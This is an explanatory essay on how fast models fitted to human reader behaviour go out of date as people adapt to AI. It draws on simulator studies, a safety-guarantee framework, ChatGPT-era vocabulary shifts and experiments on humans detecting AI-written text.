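# How long a fitted model of readers stays valid as people adapt to AI

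## Fitted models of readers and the guarantees that would rest on them

A reader model is fitted to past human data to predict what people believe after reading a text, how far they trust it, and what they do next. Large language models have made broad reader models possible, because a network trained on a great deal of human writing can also imitate a person who reads. Social scientists use such simulated people to pilot surveys and experiments. Some AI safety researchers want to put reader models to a more demanding use, in mathematical proofs that an AI system will keep its effects within agreed limits. An AI assistant affects the world largely through what people read, so a proof about its effects needs a description of its readers.

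However, readers change as they live with AI assistants. They pick up new words, learn which answers to trust, and form habits of checking or not checking. A model fitted to their behavior in 2024 may therefore describe them less accurately in later years. The model's validity interval is the time during which its error stays within a margin set in advance. The length of this interval depends on the margin chosen and has to be determined empirically.

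### Two simulators of human behavior

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built simulated counterparts ("generative agents") of 1,052 American adults. Each participant spent about two hours talking to an AI voice interviewer about their life and opinions, and the transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. To simulate each participant, the researchers put the transcript into a language model's prompt and instructed the model to imitate that person. The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (a long-running American survey of attitudes) and a personality inventory, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

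The best-known figure for these agents, 85%, uses that second round as its baseline. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief by the same team, reports that the agents replicated people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people replicated their own answers two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI personality clones, warns against reading this as 85% agreement. Raw agreement in the original analysis, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, was 65.2% for men and 65.9% for women. Park and colleagues later rebuilt the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Agreement was 69.4% for agents built from interviews alone and 72.8% for agents built from interviews and survey answers, while people agreed with their own answers 79.5% of the time. Always picking the sample's most common answer would have scored 59.3%.

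The human data were collected over a short period. The first round ran from 5 June to 6 July 2024 and the second ended on 2 August. The main comparison was with the first-round answers, which people gave after their interviews in the same round. The two-week gap between rounds was used mainly to measure how consistently people answer, and it is an easy test of consistency because, as Park and colleagues expect, few attitudes change in two weeks. On 118 of 131 comparable questions, their participants' answers correlated more strongly over two weeks than answers in the General Social Survey's own panels do over two years. The language model was changed to Opus 5.5, but it still imitates the same people as they were in the summer of 2024.

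Some human data do seem to stay accurate over time. The public General Social Survey of 2022 was already two years old when the fieldwork began, yet it matched the sample's distribution of answers better than any of the simulations did. Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to move to another option for two distributions to agree. It averaged 0.071 for the 2022 survey and 0.106 for the best simulation. The 2024 survey did no better than the 2022 one, at 0.075. But these questions are about religion, abortion or public spending, and most have little to do with anyone's experience of AI. The results are therefore weak evidence about how fast people change the way they handle a chatbot's answers.

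The five experiments are closer to what a reader model has to do, because each compares people's responses under two conditions that a language model can process as text or images. The best-informed simulations overstated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, although they ranked them almost correctly (a correlation of 0.92, from only five studies). A reader model that performed this way could help a writer choose between two drafts, but it could not certify that either was safe.

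In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) started from laboratory behavior instead of interviews. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments they had transcribed into plain language. The collection covers 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices, many in tasks where a person repeatedly chooses between gambles with unknown payoffs. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a person's next choice.

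Binz and colleagues mainly tested Centaur on the 10% of participants they had held out of training. They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the choice the person made. Centaur scored 0.44, specialist cognitive models 0.56, and Llama without the extra training 0.58. On a geometric average, Centaur gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, and the specialist models about 57%. The researchers then tested Centaur on tasks that differed more from its training data. They changed one task's cover story from spaceships to magic carpets, added a third option to a two-option gambling task, and tried logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of Psych-101. Centaur beat Llama without the extra training each time.

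These are serious tests of transfer between tasks, but they don't test transfer from one year to another, because the data are split by participant and by experiment, never by date. A temporal holdout would test this by using human data collected after the period the model was fitted to. Other groups have run some on survey simulators. Binz and colleagues also say that their data lean heavily toward learning and decision tasks and toward Western, educated populations. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of the model, argues that nobody can interpret a fine-tuned model's performance without carefully examining its training data. For a model of readers, that examination should include when the data were collected.

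### A guarantee about medical answers

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches introduced in 2024. It aims to give AI systems high-assurance, quantitative safety guarantees using three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. For example, suppose an assistant answers questions about medicines, and its operator wants the answers to mislead fewer than 2% of readers.

The safety specification states that wish precisely. It has to define who counts as a reader, what counts as being misled, and the period over which the operator computes the share. One workable definition of being misled is that, after reading the answer, the reader would take a dose or a combination of drugs that medical guidelines rule out.

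The world model is the mathematical description of how the assistant's outputs affect the world, and here that means mostly a reader model. For every answer and every kind of reader it supplies a probability that the reader ends up misled. Write m(r) for the average of that probability over the assistant's answers to readers of kind r, and p(r) for the proportion of readers who are of that kind. The verifier then has to show that

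Σ p(r) · m(r) < 0.02,

where the sum runs over all kinds of reader. Say it succeeds with room to spare and establishes a bound of 1.4%. The remaining 0.6 percentage points are the margin. As long as the reader model understates the true share by less than that, the operator's promise holds.

A margin of 0.6 points is small compared with the errors of existing simulators. The best prompted simulation in the Stanford work had an average total variation distance of 0.106 across its questions. On a yes/no question, that distance is the error in the predicted share, so 0.106 means an error of more than ten points. A model built only for medical answers might do far better, but a general-purpose simulator as accurate as the Stanford one would probably miss the margin at validation, before anyone's habits had changed.

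The framework ranks world models on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 0 there is no explicit world model. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. At level 2, machine learning produces a generative model over causal models, which people can test against models from the scientific literature. Level 3 requires causal models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 requires models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law. Level 5 uses no world model and requires safety in every conceivable world. The interview-based agents and Centaur are at level 1 because they are language models whose internal workings nobody has audited.

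That ranking limits what the verifier can do. It can feed thousands of answers to simulated readers, count how many are misled, and put a statistical bound on the result, but it cannot inspect a simulated reader's reasons for believing one answer and doubting another. It therefore cannot tell whether those reasons would still hold if circumstances changed.

Black-box models can help people build more legible ones. In a study of how people choose between two products using four experts' ratings, Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but a simple written rule did not, and used them to improve the rule. The final rule combines counting the favorable ratings with deferring to the most reliable experts, and it fitted the data about as well as Centaur did. An expert could audit such a rule and see which part had become outdated. But the study covered only one kind of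 decision, with fewer than a hundred participants, and writing down how the public misunderstands medical advice is a much larger job.

Public funding in this area has lately gone to easier subjects than people. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a program called Safeguarded AI. In its revised program thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann recalls that the original aim in early 2024 was to show that frontier AI could deliver economic value in business-critical and safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. She adds that the program's thinking has evolved. ARIA's current program page describes eight new projects, sharing £22 million, on whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Software can change too, but neither software nor hardware becomes more trusting after months of good instructions, as people might.

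### Why the guarantee can lapse

The researchers who proposed guaranteed-safe AI advise designers to assume distribution shift, meaning that the situations a system meets will come to differ from the data behind its world model. In one of their examples, an estimate of how safe autonomous cars are may fail once human drivers get used to them. For instance, a driver might keep a distance from driverless cars at first, then start cutting in after a year of seeing that they always brake. The estimate could have been accurate about both the cars and the drivers when it was made.

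The framework also includes a simple formula for how confidence in a guarantee declines over time. If the chance of an error in any one period is ε, the chance of getting through n periods without one is (1 − ε)^n. For example, if ε is 0.001 a day, an operator has 99.9% confidence that the guarantee will hold tomorrow, but only about 69% confidence (0.999^365) that it will hold for a full year.

The calculation assumes that ε stays constant, but there is little reason to expect that with readers. If the daily chance climbs steadily from 0.001 to 0.002 over the year as more people settle into new habits, the final figure is about 58%. If it falls steadily to zero because the novelty wears off, the figure is about 83%. The formula also doesn't supply ε, so somebody has to estimate it by watching people. And it treats failure as an event on a particular day, whereas habits mostly shift by degrees.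 The share of misled readers might rise slowly from 1.4% toward 2% for months before anything counts as an error.

What the operator should do about such a gradual change depends on its source. Drift is any change over time in the population or in how it responds, and the medical assistant can face several kinds.

The mix of readers may change. Suppose the 1.4% came from a rate of 1% among readers under 65, who made up four-fifths of the audience, and 3% among older readers. A chain of clinics then offers the assistant to its patients, and older people become three-fifths of the audience. The overall share rises to 2.2%, above the limit, although no individual responds differently. This kind of drift is the easiest to repair, because the operator can count the new audience, correct p(r) and run the verifier again without new experiments on readers.

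Response drift is harder to correct, because the same person, or the same kind of person, responds differently to the same text. A forty-year-old woman might phone her pharmacist about every answer in her first month with the assistant and have stopped by the sixth. Her exposure, meaning her accumulated contact with AI assistants and their writing, has changed how she responds to an answer, and an error is now more likely to mislead her. If such changes add 0.7 percentage points to the rate in both age groups, the rate for the original audience reaches 2.1%. Reweighting cannot correct this, because m(r) itself is out of date; only fresh data from real readers can. The drift could also run the other way. If readers became better at spotting doubtful answers, the guarantee would still hold but would be stricter than necessary.

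Performative shift is drift caused by deploying the model or the system that uses it. Suppose the operator advertises the assistant as verified to mislead fewer than 2% of readers, and people stop checking its answers because of the advertisement. Advertising the guarantee has then helped to undermine an assumption it rests on. Performative shift is defined by its cause, so it overlaps with the other two categories. The woman who stopped phoning her pharmacist is a case of performative shift if this assistant's good record taught her to relax, but not if she picked up the habit from another company's chatbot. Deployment can also alter the mix of readers, for instance when a reputation for safety draws in sicker and more anxious people. The cause matters for the repair because an operator who refits the reader model after a performative shift and deploys the updated assistant may change the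 readers again.

The proof is still correct two years later. It shows that if readers of each kind respond as m(r) predicts, and come in the proportions p(r), then the assistant misleads at most 1.4% of them. The promise to the public leaves out these conditions, but it holds only while they are close enough to the facts. A more cautious verifier could require the bound to hold for a set of possible reader behaviors instead of one predicted behavior. The guarantee would then tolerate more change, but only within that set.

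Rerunning the verifier would therefore give no warning, because with the same assistant, specification and reader model it would return 1.4% however much real readers had changed. Detecting such changes requires revalidation, which means checking the reader model against fresh human data and then renewing or withdrawing the guarantee.

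## Words taken up from ChatGPT and later dropped

Vocabulary is the easiest kind of adaptation to AI to put a date on, because papers and podcasts are dated. The best-known case is "delve," a verb that early versions of ChatGPT used far more often than people did. People wrote and said it more after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and less from 2024 onward. The case shows how fast a habit learned from an AI system can form and reverse. It can't supply an error rate for a reader model, though, because word counts measure writing and speaking, while a reader model has to predict how people respond to what they read. Someone who no longer writes "delve" may trust a chatbot's medical answers as much as ever.

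### The turn in scientific abstracts

In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) measured how often words appeared per 10,000 abstracts each month, using the 1,294,653 papers posted to arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, between January 2018 and December 2024. "Delve" and "showcasing" peaked in the first three months of 2024. From April, "delve," "intricate" and several similar words became less common.

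In March and April 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues published two analyses that named words typical of ChatGPT. One covered peer reviews at AI conferences and listed words including "meticulous" and "intricate." The other covered scientific papers and listed "pivotal," "intricate," "realm" and "showcasing." Use of these words began to fall almost at once. Meanwhile "significant," which ChatGPT also overuses, kept rising, and "is" and "are," which it tends to edit out, kept falling. Geng and Trotta suggest that these ordinary words escaped notice because nobody suspects a paper for containing "significant." They had named that word in a 2024 paper, but other researchers had cited that paper only 11 times, compared with 87 and 58 times for the two analyses by Liang's group.

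Use of "delve" could fall even if authors rely on chatbots as much as before, because they can remove most of the telltale words by telling the chatbot to avoid them. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o mini to avoid four of these words while revising real abstracts, the words became rarer in its output but didn't disappear.

*LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) models this behavior mathematically. A writer decides what share of a text to hand to a language model and how much of a telltale feature, such as stock phrases, to edit out afterwards. The writer weighs the quality of the result against the effort and the penalty for getting caught. For every type of writer, access to a language model increases the amount of the feature in the text or leaves it unchanged, and a detector then reduces it or leaves it unchanged. Yet the detector leads some writers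 to hand over more of the text. They had held back because stock phrases spoiled the result, and they have less reason to do so once they must remove those phrases anyway.

The same researchers looked for this rise and fall in computer science abstracts. They split 2014 to 2025 into nine overlapping three-year windows and took the 100 words that changed most in each. Many more style words rose and then fell in the 2022–2025 window than in any of the eight earlier ones, while the number of topic words that did so changed much less. So ordinary changes in academic fashion probably don't explain the pattern.

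Most words that rose have not come back down, however. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked 14,484 words through the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. After 2022, 796 words surged, 71 rose and then dropped, and 199 declined. By that count, only about one in twelve of the words that rose had dropped again by 2025. Some of the 796 may have risen for reasons unrelated to AI, since the method only detects a change of trend in 2022, but the rise and fall of "delve" is still not typical.

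### From writing to unscripted speech

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* because people talking without a script have to come up with a word like "delve" themselves, whereas a chatbot may have put it into an abstract and the author only left it there. The current version of the paper covers episodes up to April 2026. The team kept only episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking. To remove scripted conversations, they trained a classifier on 399 episodes that three listeners had rated for hesitations, repetitions and filler words. This left 824,634 episodes, or about 737,000 hours of talk.

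Words go in and out of fashion without AI, so a rise in a word's use after November 2022 would not by itself show that ChatGPT caused it. The researchers needed to estimate how common "delve" would have been if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. They used a synthetic control, an artificial comparison case built from things the event should not have affected.

They measured the share of episodes each month that contained "delve" in any of its forms, then chose comparison words, called donors. They excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve," because a speaker who says "delve" more often may say a synonym less often. They also excluded words that GPT models clearly overuse or underuse. The donors were the 100 remaining words whose frequency had stayed closest to that of "delve" over the six years before the release.

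A computer then searched for the mix of donors that best reproduced the history of "delve" before ChatGPT:

synthetic frequency in month t = Σ wⱼ · (frequency of donor j in month t),

where no weight wⱼ is negative and the weights add up to one. The search gave the largest weights to "arc" (0.24), "dose" (0.20), "convey" (0.16), "trauma" (0.12) and "Mars" (0.11). It is an odd list, but the donors only have to match "delve" in frequency, and a similar meaning would be a drawback. After November 2022 the weights stay fixed, and the mix estimates how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. The gap between the estimate and the real frequency is the estimated effect.

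Finally, the researchers repeated the analysis with each of the 100 donor words in place of "delve." ChatGPT should have had no particular effect on those words, so their gaps show how large a gap can arise by chance.

The table gives the results for two periods, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
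| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| Sample across categories | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |

The rise in science and technology podcasts is well supported, because none of the 100 donors showed one as large. The rise in the sample across categories was small enough to be chance, so it doesn't show that English speakers in general took up "delve." The people who took it up were mostly in fields where AI-written text was already common.

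The gap peaked around the middle of 2024 and then closed. It is much less certain that it then reversed, with people using "delve" less than they would have without ChatGPT. The 15% shortfall in science and technology is compatible with no shortfall at all. The interval excludes zero only in the sample across categories, and only barely (p = 0.05). That sample and the sports podcasts show the largest shortfalls, although use of the word had not risen much in either. People there may have avoided a word they had never picked up from ChatGPT, or a mix of "arc," "dose" and "Mars" may have become a worse stand-in for "delve" three years after ChatGPT's release.

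Yakura and colleagues examined the 36 words that GPT models overused most. In science and technology podcasts, 28 of them became more common in the first 18 months, 13 of them clearly. "Boast," "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their expected level, while "underscore" declined in speech from the start.

### The picture-guessing experiment

The podcast data can't show whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change how a particular person speaks, so Yakura and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 496 people in April 2026. Each participant played 12 rounds of a guessing game with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, working out which of six pictures the chatbot was describing. After each round, the participant described the target picture aloud. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to use only one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "cup" and "mug" or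 "fix" and "repair," and had chosen that word at random for each participant.

Participants used a given word 61% of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 17% of the time if the chatbot had used its synonym. They then spent three minutes on arithmetic and pattern puzzles before describing new pictures for an imagined human partner, with no chatbot present. In these later descriptions, the figures were 58% and 23%. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

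This experiment is closer than the word counts to what a reader model predicts, because people read a text and the researchers recorded what they did next. Random assignment also rules out the possibility that the chatbot was merely following the participants' habits. But the experiment covered a single session, and the difference had already shrunk from 44 percentage points to about 35 after three minutes, so the result doesn't show how much would remain after three months. The experiment also used neutral words such as "mug," which no one is judged for saying, so it tests how people pick up a word from a chatbot but not why they later drop it.

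### Newer models or warier people

One explanation for the fall of "delve" is that ChatGPT began using it less, so people who copy the chatbot as readily as before had less of it to copy. Yakura and colleagues had successive models revise arXiv abstracts written before ChatGPT. Revision by GPT-3.5 Turbo multiplied the odds of finding "delve" by about 380, by GPT-4 Turbo by 100 and by GPT-4o by 40, while GPT-5 cut the odds to about 0.7 of their level in the original abstracts. GPT-4o replaced GPT-3.5 as the default on ChatGPT's free tier in May 2024, close to when "delve" peaked in podcasts.

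The rival explanation is that people learned to avoid "delve". Geng and Trotta favor it because use of the word in abstracts began to fall in April 2024, before GPT-4o came out. They argue that a drop caused by a new model would have come later. This argument is good but not decisive, because the version of GPT-4 Turbo that Yakura and colleagues tested dates from 9 April 2024 and already used "delve" much less than GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

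The words that researchers singled out did not fall together, though they should have if bad publicity drives avoidance. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI for 80 terms associated with language models. "Intricate" appeared in 13.5% of articles in 2024 and 10.7% in 2025. "Pivotal," which Liang's group had listed with "intricate," stayed level at about 18%. "Innovative," from their list for peer reviews, rose from 19.1% to 20.7%. Publicity may still matter, since "delve" became a joke in a way that "innovative" never did, but testing that would require a measure of press coverage for each word.

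Comparing speech with writing doesn't settle why use of these words fell either. "Meticulous" fell from 3.5% of MDPI articles in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, but its use has held up in podcasts. This could mean newer models use the word less often in the text they produce for writers, while speakers keep a habit they formed earlier. It could equally mean people avoid a word that might make readers suspect AI use when they edit, but forget to avoid it when they talk.

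Bekkerman and colleagues mention both model updates and public awareness as possible causes of the decline, and Jagadeesan and colleagues say their counts can't rule out newer models. The early decline in abstracts makes it likely that some authors avoided the words. The cause in speech is still uncertain. A lasting fall below the level expected without ChatGPT would suggest avoidance, because a fading habit should only return use to that level. But this is the least certain part of the podcast results, and GPT-5's underuse of "delve" could also push people slightly below that level.

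Better evidence would come from changing either the model or the press coverage while holding the other constant. Researchers could give everyone the same old model for several weeks, have a random half read a news story about "delve" as a sign of AI writing, and record how both halves speak. A company with access to its users' drafts could check whether people began deleting the word more often after March 2024 while the model stayed the same. Researchers could also compare words that newer models dropped without press attention with words that the press mocked but the models kept.

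The answer matters for forecasting because only one of the explanations involves response drift. If ChatGPT changed and people did not, they still respond to a given text as they used to, and a model of how people pick up words would remain valid as long as someone gave it the new output. The forecaster would mainly need to follow releases, and a company could even predict the effect of its next model before launch. If people learned to avoid the word, the same text now affects them differently, and the fitted model is out of date. This change may also come within weeks of a widely read article, and a forecaster who only followed releases would miss it. Publishing a list of telltale words could even trigger it.

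### A forecast from early 2024

Suppose a forecaster in early 2024 wanted to predict what share of scientific articles would contain each of these words in 2025. The last complete year of data was 2023, so the simplest method was to draw a straight line through the 2022 and 2023 figures and extend it by two years. The share for "delve" rose by 1.8 points to 2.3% in 2023, and two more increases of that size give 5.9%. The table shows the same calculation for four other words, using the shares of MDPI articles that Thelwall and Kousha report.

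| Word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Forecast for 2025 | Actual 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 5.9% | 2.1% |
| intricate | 1.6% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 15.4% | 10.7% |
| pivotal | 4.5% | 8.3% | 17.9% | 15.9% | 18.0% |
| underscores | 0.7% | 3.8% | 15.6% | 10.0% | 22.8% |
| enhance | 29.2% | 37.1% | 52.1% | 52.9% | 65.3% |

The forecast for "delve" is almost three times the true figure, and the one for "underscores" is less than half. Since one is too high and the other too low, no single correction would fix both. Assuming steady percentage growth would have made the forecast for "delve" far worse. The share of articles using the word grew 4.6-fold from 2022 to 2023, and would have reached almost half after two more years at that rate.

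Another year of data would have made the straight-line forecast for "delve" worse. A line through 2023 and 2024 gives 7.5% for 2025. The decline that Geng and Trotta found in monthly abstracts from April 2024 doesn't appear in yearly figures for published articles until 2025, partly because articles are published some time after they are written. A forecaster who tracked the monthly abstracts would have seen the decline earlier, but would still have had to guess which other words would decline too.

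In early 2024, speakers on science and technology podcasts used "delve" 44% more than expected. By the winter of 2025–26, their use was an estimated 15% below the expected level. A model fitted in early 2024 that assumed the increase was permanent would therefore have predicted a figure about 70% too high for that winter (1.44 divided by 0.85). Given the uncertainty in the later estimate, the prediction could have been anywhere from a third too high to double the true figure.

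A single model fitted to all of science would also have mispredicted individual fields, because word use changed at different rates in each. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, found that the share of publications containing "delve" grew by about 3,700% in materials science between 2022 and 2024. In psychology and the social sciences, the use of words associated with LLMs grew by less than 500%, partly because scholars in some of these fields already used "delve" more.

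Assuming no change after 2023 would have given the most accurate 2025 forecast for "delve" (2.3%, against an actual 2.1%). That is luck, because the same assumption misses the 2024 figure by more than half and puts "underscores" at a sixth of its true level in 2025. Someone who measured "delve" only in 2023 and 2025 would have found almost the same share of articles both times, and would have missed that the share doubled and then fell sharply in between.

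## Readers who learn to recognise AI-written text

People who know which words ChatGPT overuses can apply that knowledge when they read as well as when they write. A reader who spots a chatbot's phrasing in an opinion column may trust the columnist less, even though the same words would have convinced them a year earlier. A reader model fitted before people learned to do this would mispredict how such readers respond. But this kind of response drift occurs only if contact with AI text makes people better at recognising it and recognising it changes their response. Researchers have mostly tested these two conditions separately.

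Recognising AI-written text matters mainly for unlabelled text, such as a news article, a colleague's email or a stranger's post. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine already knows that an AI is answering.

### Nine readers and 300 articles

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired nine freelancers, all native English speakers, to judge whether a person or an AI had written various articles. The human articles came from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. The researchers gave a language model the headline, subtitle and target length of each one and had it write a counterpart. The freelancers read batches of 60 articles, half of them by AI, in random order. They labeled each article, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a paragraph explaining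 their decision. They got no feedback on which labels were wrong.

GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first batch. Four of the freelancers never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing. They caught 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is little better than guessing. The other five, who often used language models for writing and editing, caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged 3.3%. The poor detectors were almost as confident as the good ones, averaging 4.03 against 4.39.

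Only the five good detectors went on to the other four batches. The table gives their average scores as individuals.

| Source of the AI articles | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 10% |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 95% | 4% |
| o1-pro | 79% | 3% |
| o1-pro, told to avoid the detectors' clues | 74% | 7% |

A majority vote of the five readers was right about 299 of the 300 articles. But people usually read alone, so the individual averages are more useful for a reader model.

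The drop in the last two rows is mostly due to one person, who caught 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of the ones it wrote to avoid detection. This reader had treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro uses both. Another of the five, who had never used Claude and relied heavily on vocabulary, caught only 80% of Claude's articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in that batch. Three others who were new to Claude caught nearly all of its articles, so much of the skill carries over from one model to another. But some of the skill is knowledge of a particular model's habits, which can go out of date when a new model is released.

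Vocabulary was the most common clue, mentioned in 53% of the explanations, followed by sentence structure in 36%, for example when an article kept listing things in threes. The detectors also mentioned flawless grammar, a lack of surprises, and quotations in which every expert talked the same way. One noticed the names, and an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. The poor detectors looked at some of the same features but drew the wrong conclusions. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI, whereas the good detectors knew which words chatbots overuse. The poor detectors also believed that people write more grammatically than machines.

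When readers who were good at detecting AI text wrongly flagged a human article, they cited vocabulary in 31% of their explanations, typically because the writer had used a word like "delve" or "crucial." Vocabulary becomes a less reliable clue as people pick up chatbots' words, and it catches less AI text once newer models stop using those words, as they did with "delve."

### Why frequent users may be better detectors

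These results don't show that using ChatGPT made anyone better at detecting AI-written text. An experienced copy editor may have been good at judging prose long before 2022, and clients may hire her to clean up AI drafts for that reason. She would then be both a frequent user and a good detector, but using ChatGPT would not have caused her skill.

The recruitment adds to this problem. Russell and colleagues began with five freelancers of varied backgrounds, one of whom scored almost perfectly, and then looked for four more people with backgrounds like that person's. All four did well, so the first result was not a fluke. But people with similar backgrounds share more than their use of ChatGPT, and the study can't show which shared trait matters. To find out, researchers would have to test people, have a random half edit AI drafts for several months, and then test everyone again.

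A larger study, *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), found no link between how often 254 Czech speakers said they used language models and how well they recognized AI text. The margin of error is wide enough that daily users' odds of a right answer could be twice those of people who never use AI. That would still be a much smaller difference than the one between the two groups of freelancers, whose accuracy in the first batch was about 95% and 52%. In its review of earlier work, *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) also reports that more contact with a mix of human and AI content online doesn't improve detection and may make AI text seem more human.

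The kind of contact people have with AI text could explain the difference. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a draft and then edits it knows that a machine wrote every sentence, so each draft is a labeled example. Someone who scrolls past AI-written posts rarely finds out which ones they were. This explanation would fit both results, since the freelancers who used language models only for other tasks were also poor detectors. But neither study tested it, and the studies also differed in language and text length. If it is right, a forecaster predicting how fast people will learn to recognize AI text should ask how many people edit it rather than how many see it.

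### Training with immediate feedback

The Czech study mainly tested whether feedback can teach people to recognise AI-written text. Milička and colleagues took existing Czech texts of many kinds, from fiction to blogs, and had GPT-4o continue each one from its first 500 words. Participants saw two extracts of about 100 words side by side, one from GPT-4o's continuation and one from the rest of the original. They said which was easier to read, which they thought a person had written, and how confident they were.

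Each participant judged 17 such pairs, not counting three attention checks. A random half learned after each pair whether they had been right, while the others saw their results only at the end. The group with immediate feedback chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the other group and 50% expected from guessing. The odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each trial in the group with immediate feedback, but did not clearly improve in the other group.

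Participants found the AI extract easier to read in about 70% of pairs. They also tended to believe that the easier extract was the human one, so they often chose wrongly. In the group without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were 7.9 times higher when participants found the human extract easier. In the group given feedback, the ratio was 3.4, so those participants relied on the belief less but did not abandon it.

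Feedback also made people's confidence more accurate. Without it, participants were least accurate when they were most confident, getting fewer than half of those answers right. Participants who received feedback were usually correct when they were highly confident.

The experiment assigned feedback at random, so it shows that people can learn to recognise AI text, which a comparison of existing users could not show. Participants did the test in one sitting, with AI text from GPT-4o alone, so the experiment doesn't show how long the skill lasts or whether it works on text from other models. Most participants were students or recent graduates.

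Brief instruction has worked less well. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) describes a 2021 study in which Elizabeth Clark and colleagues trained people to spot text by GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Guidelines, annotated examples and side-by-side comparisons raised accuracy only to about 55%.

Practice may help a little too. The 1,054 participants in *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) could not distinguish human-written from AI-written news overall, but accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 judgments. After about 30 it fell, and people increasingly answered "fake," which the study attributes to fatigue. However, participants averaged only about two judgments each (2,318 in total), so these trends describe the few who kept going, who may not be typical.

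### How readers respond to a disclosure

*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) measured how readers' opinion of an author changes when they are told that AI wrote or edited part of a text. Each of 261 Japanese participants read four texts, such as a thank-you letter, a news report or a passage from a novel, and rated the supposed author's trustworthiness, warmth, competence and likability. The researchers then told them that some percentage of the text was AI-generated or AI-edited, highlighted those sentences, and asked for the ratings again. In fact, GPT-4o had written all the texts, and the researchers had picked the percentage at random, from 0 to 100.

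Readers' opinion of an author fell further the more of the text they believed came from AI. Writers of personal letters lost more perceived trustworthiness, warmth and likability than writers of factual descriptions, but less perceived competence. One participant doubted the sincerity of an apology letter after hearing that AI had contributed 10% of it. Some people who heard that AI had contributed none of the text thought better of the author than before.

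This is close to a direct test of whether the same text can get a different response, because the same person rated it twice. But asking people the same questions immediately after telling them about AI also hints at what the researchers expect. Readers in daily life aren't told, so they form a suspicion that may be weak or wrong, and it might affect them less than being told.

Participants also rated their own AI literacy, including their ability to detect AI and to use it. Among those who rated themselves higher, a large AI share lowered ratings less. For instance, it reduced the author's perceived trustworthiness and likability less among readers who rated themselves better at detecting AI.

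If contact with AI increases both literacy and the ability to recognize AI text, more readers will notice that a text came from a chatbot, but those who notice will mind less. Their trust in AI may also grow with repeated use. We therefore can't predict from improving detection alone whether readers will become more or less accepting. The evidence on literacy also compares different people, so it doesn't show that any one reader becomes more tolerant over time. It relies on self-assessment too, which was a poor guide to actual skill among the Czech participants.

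The penalty for disclosure also appears in English, at least for creative writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments in which people evaluated poems and stories by ChatGPT. Disclosing the use of AI lowered evaluations by 6.2% on average across about 27,000 participants, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a summary from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross. Nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced the penalty, including describing the work as a collaboration with a person.

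### How readers respond when nobody mentions AI

AI-written text often does better than human text when readers don't know AI was involved. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), British adults wrote paragraphs about political issues. A chatbot (Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT) then wrote another version from the writer's paragraph, bullet points or numerical rating of their opinion, and the writer could edit the chatbot's version. Other people rated both versions on 29 questions. AI assistance made writers seem more confident, more educated and more extreme in their opinions.

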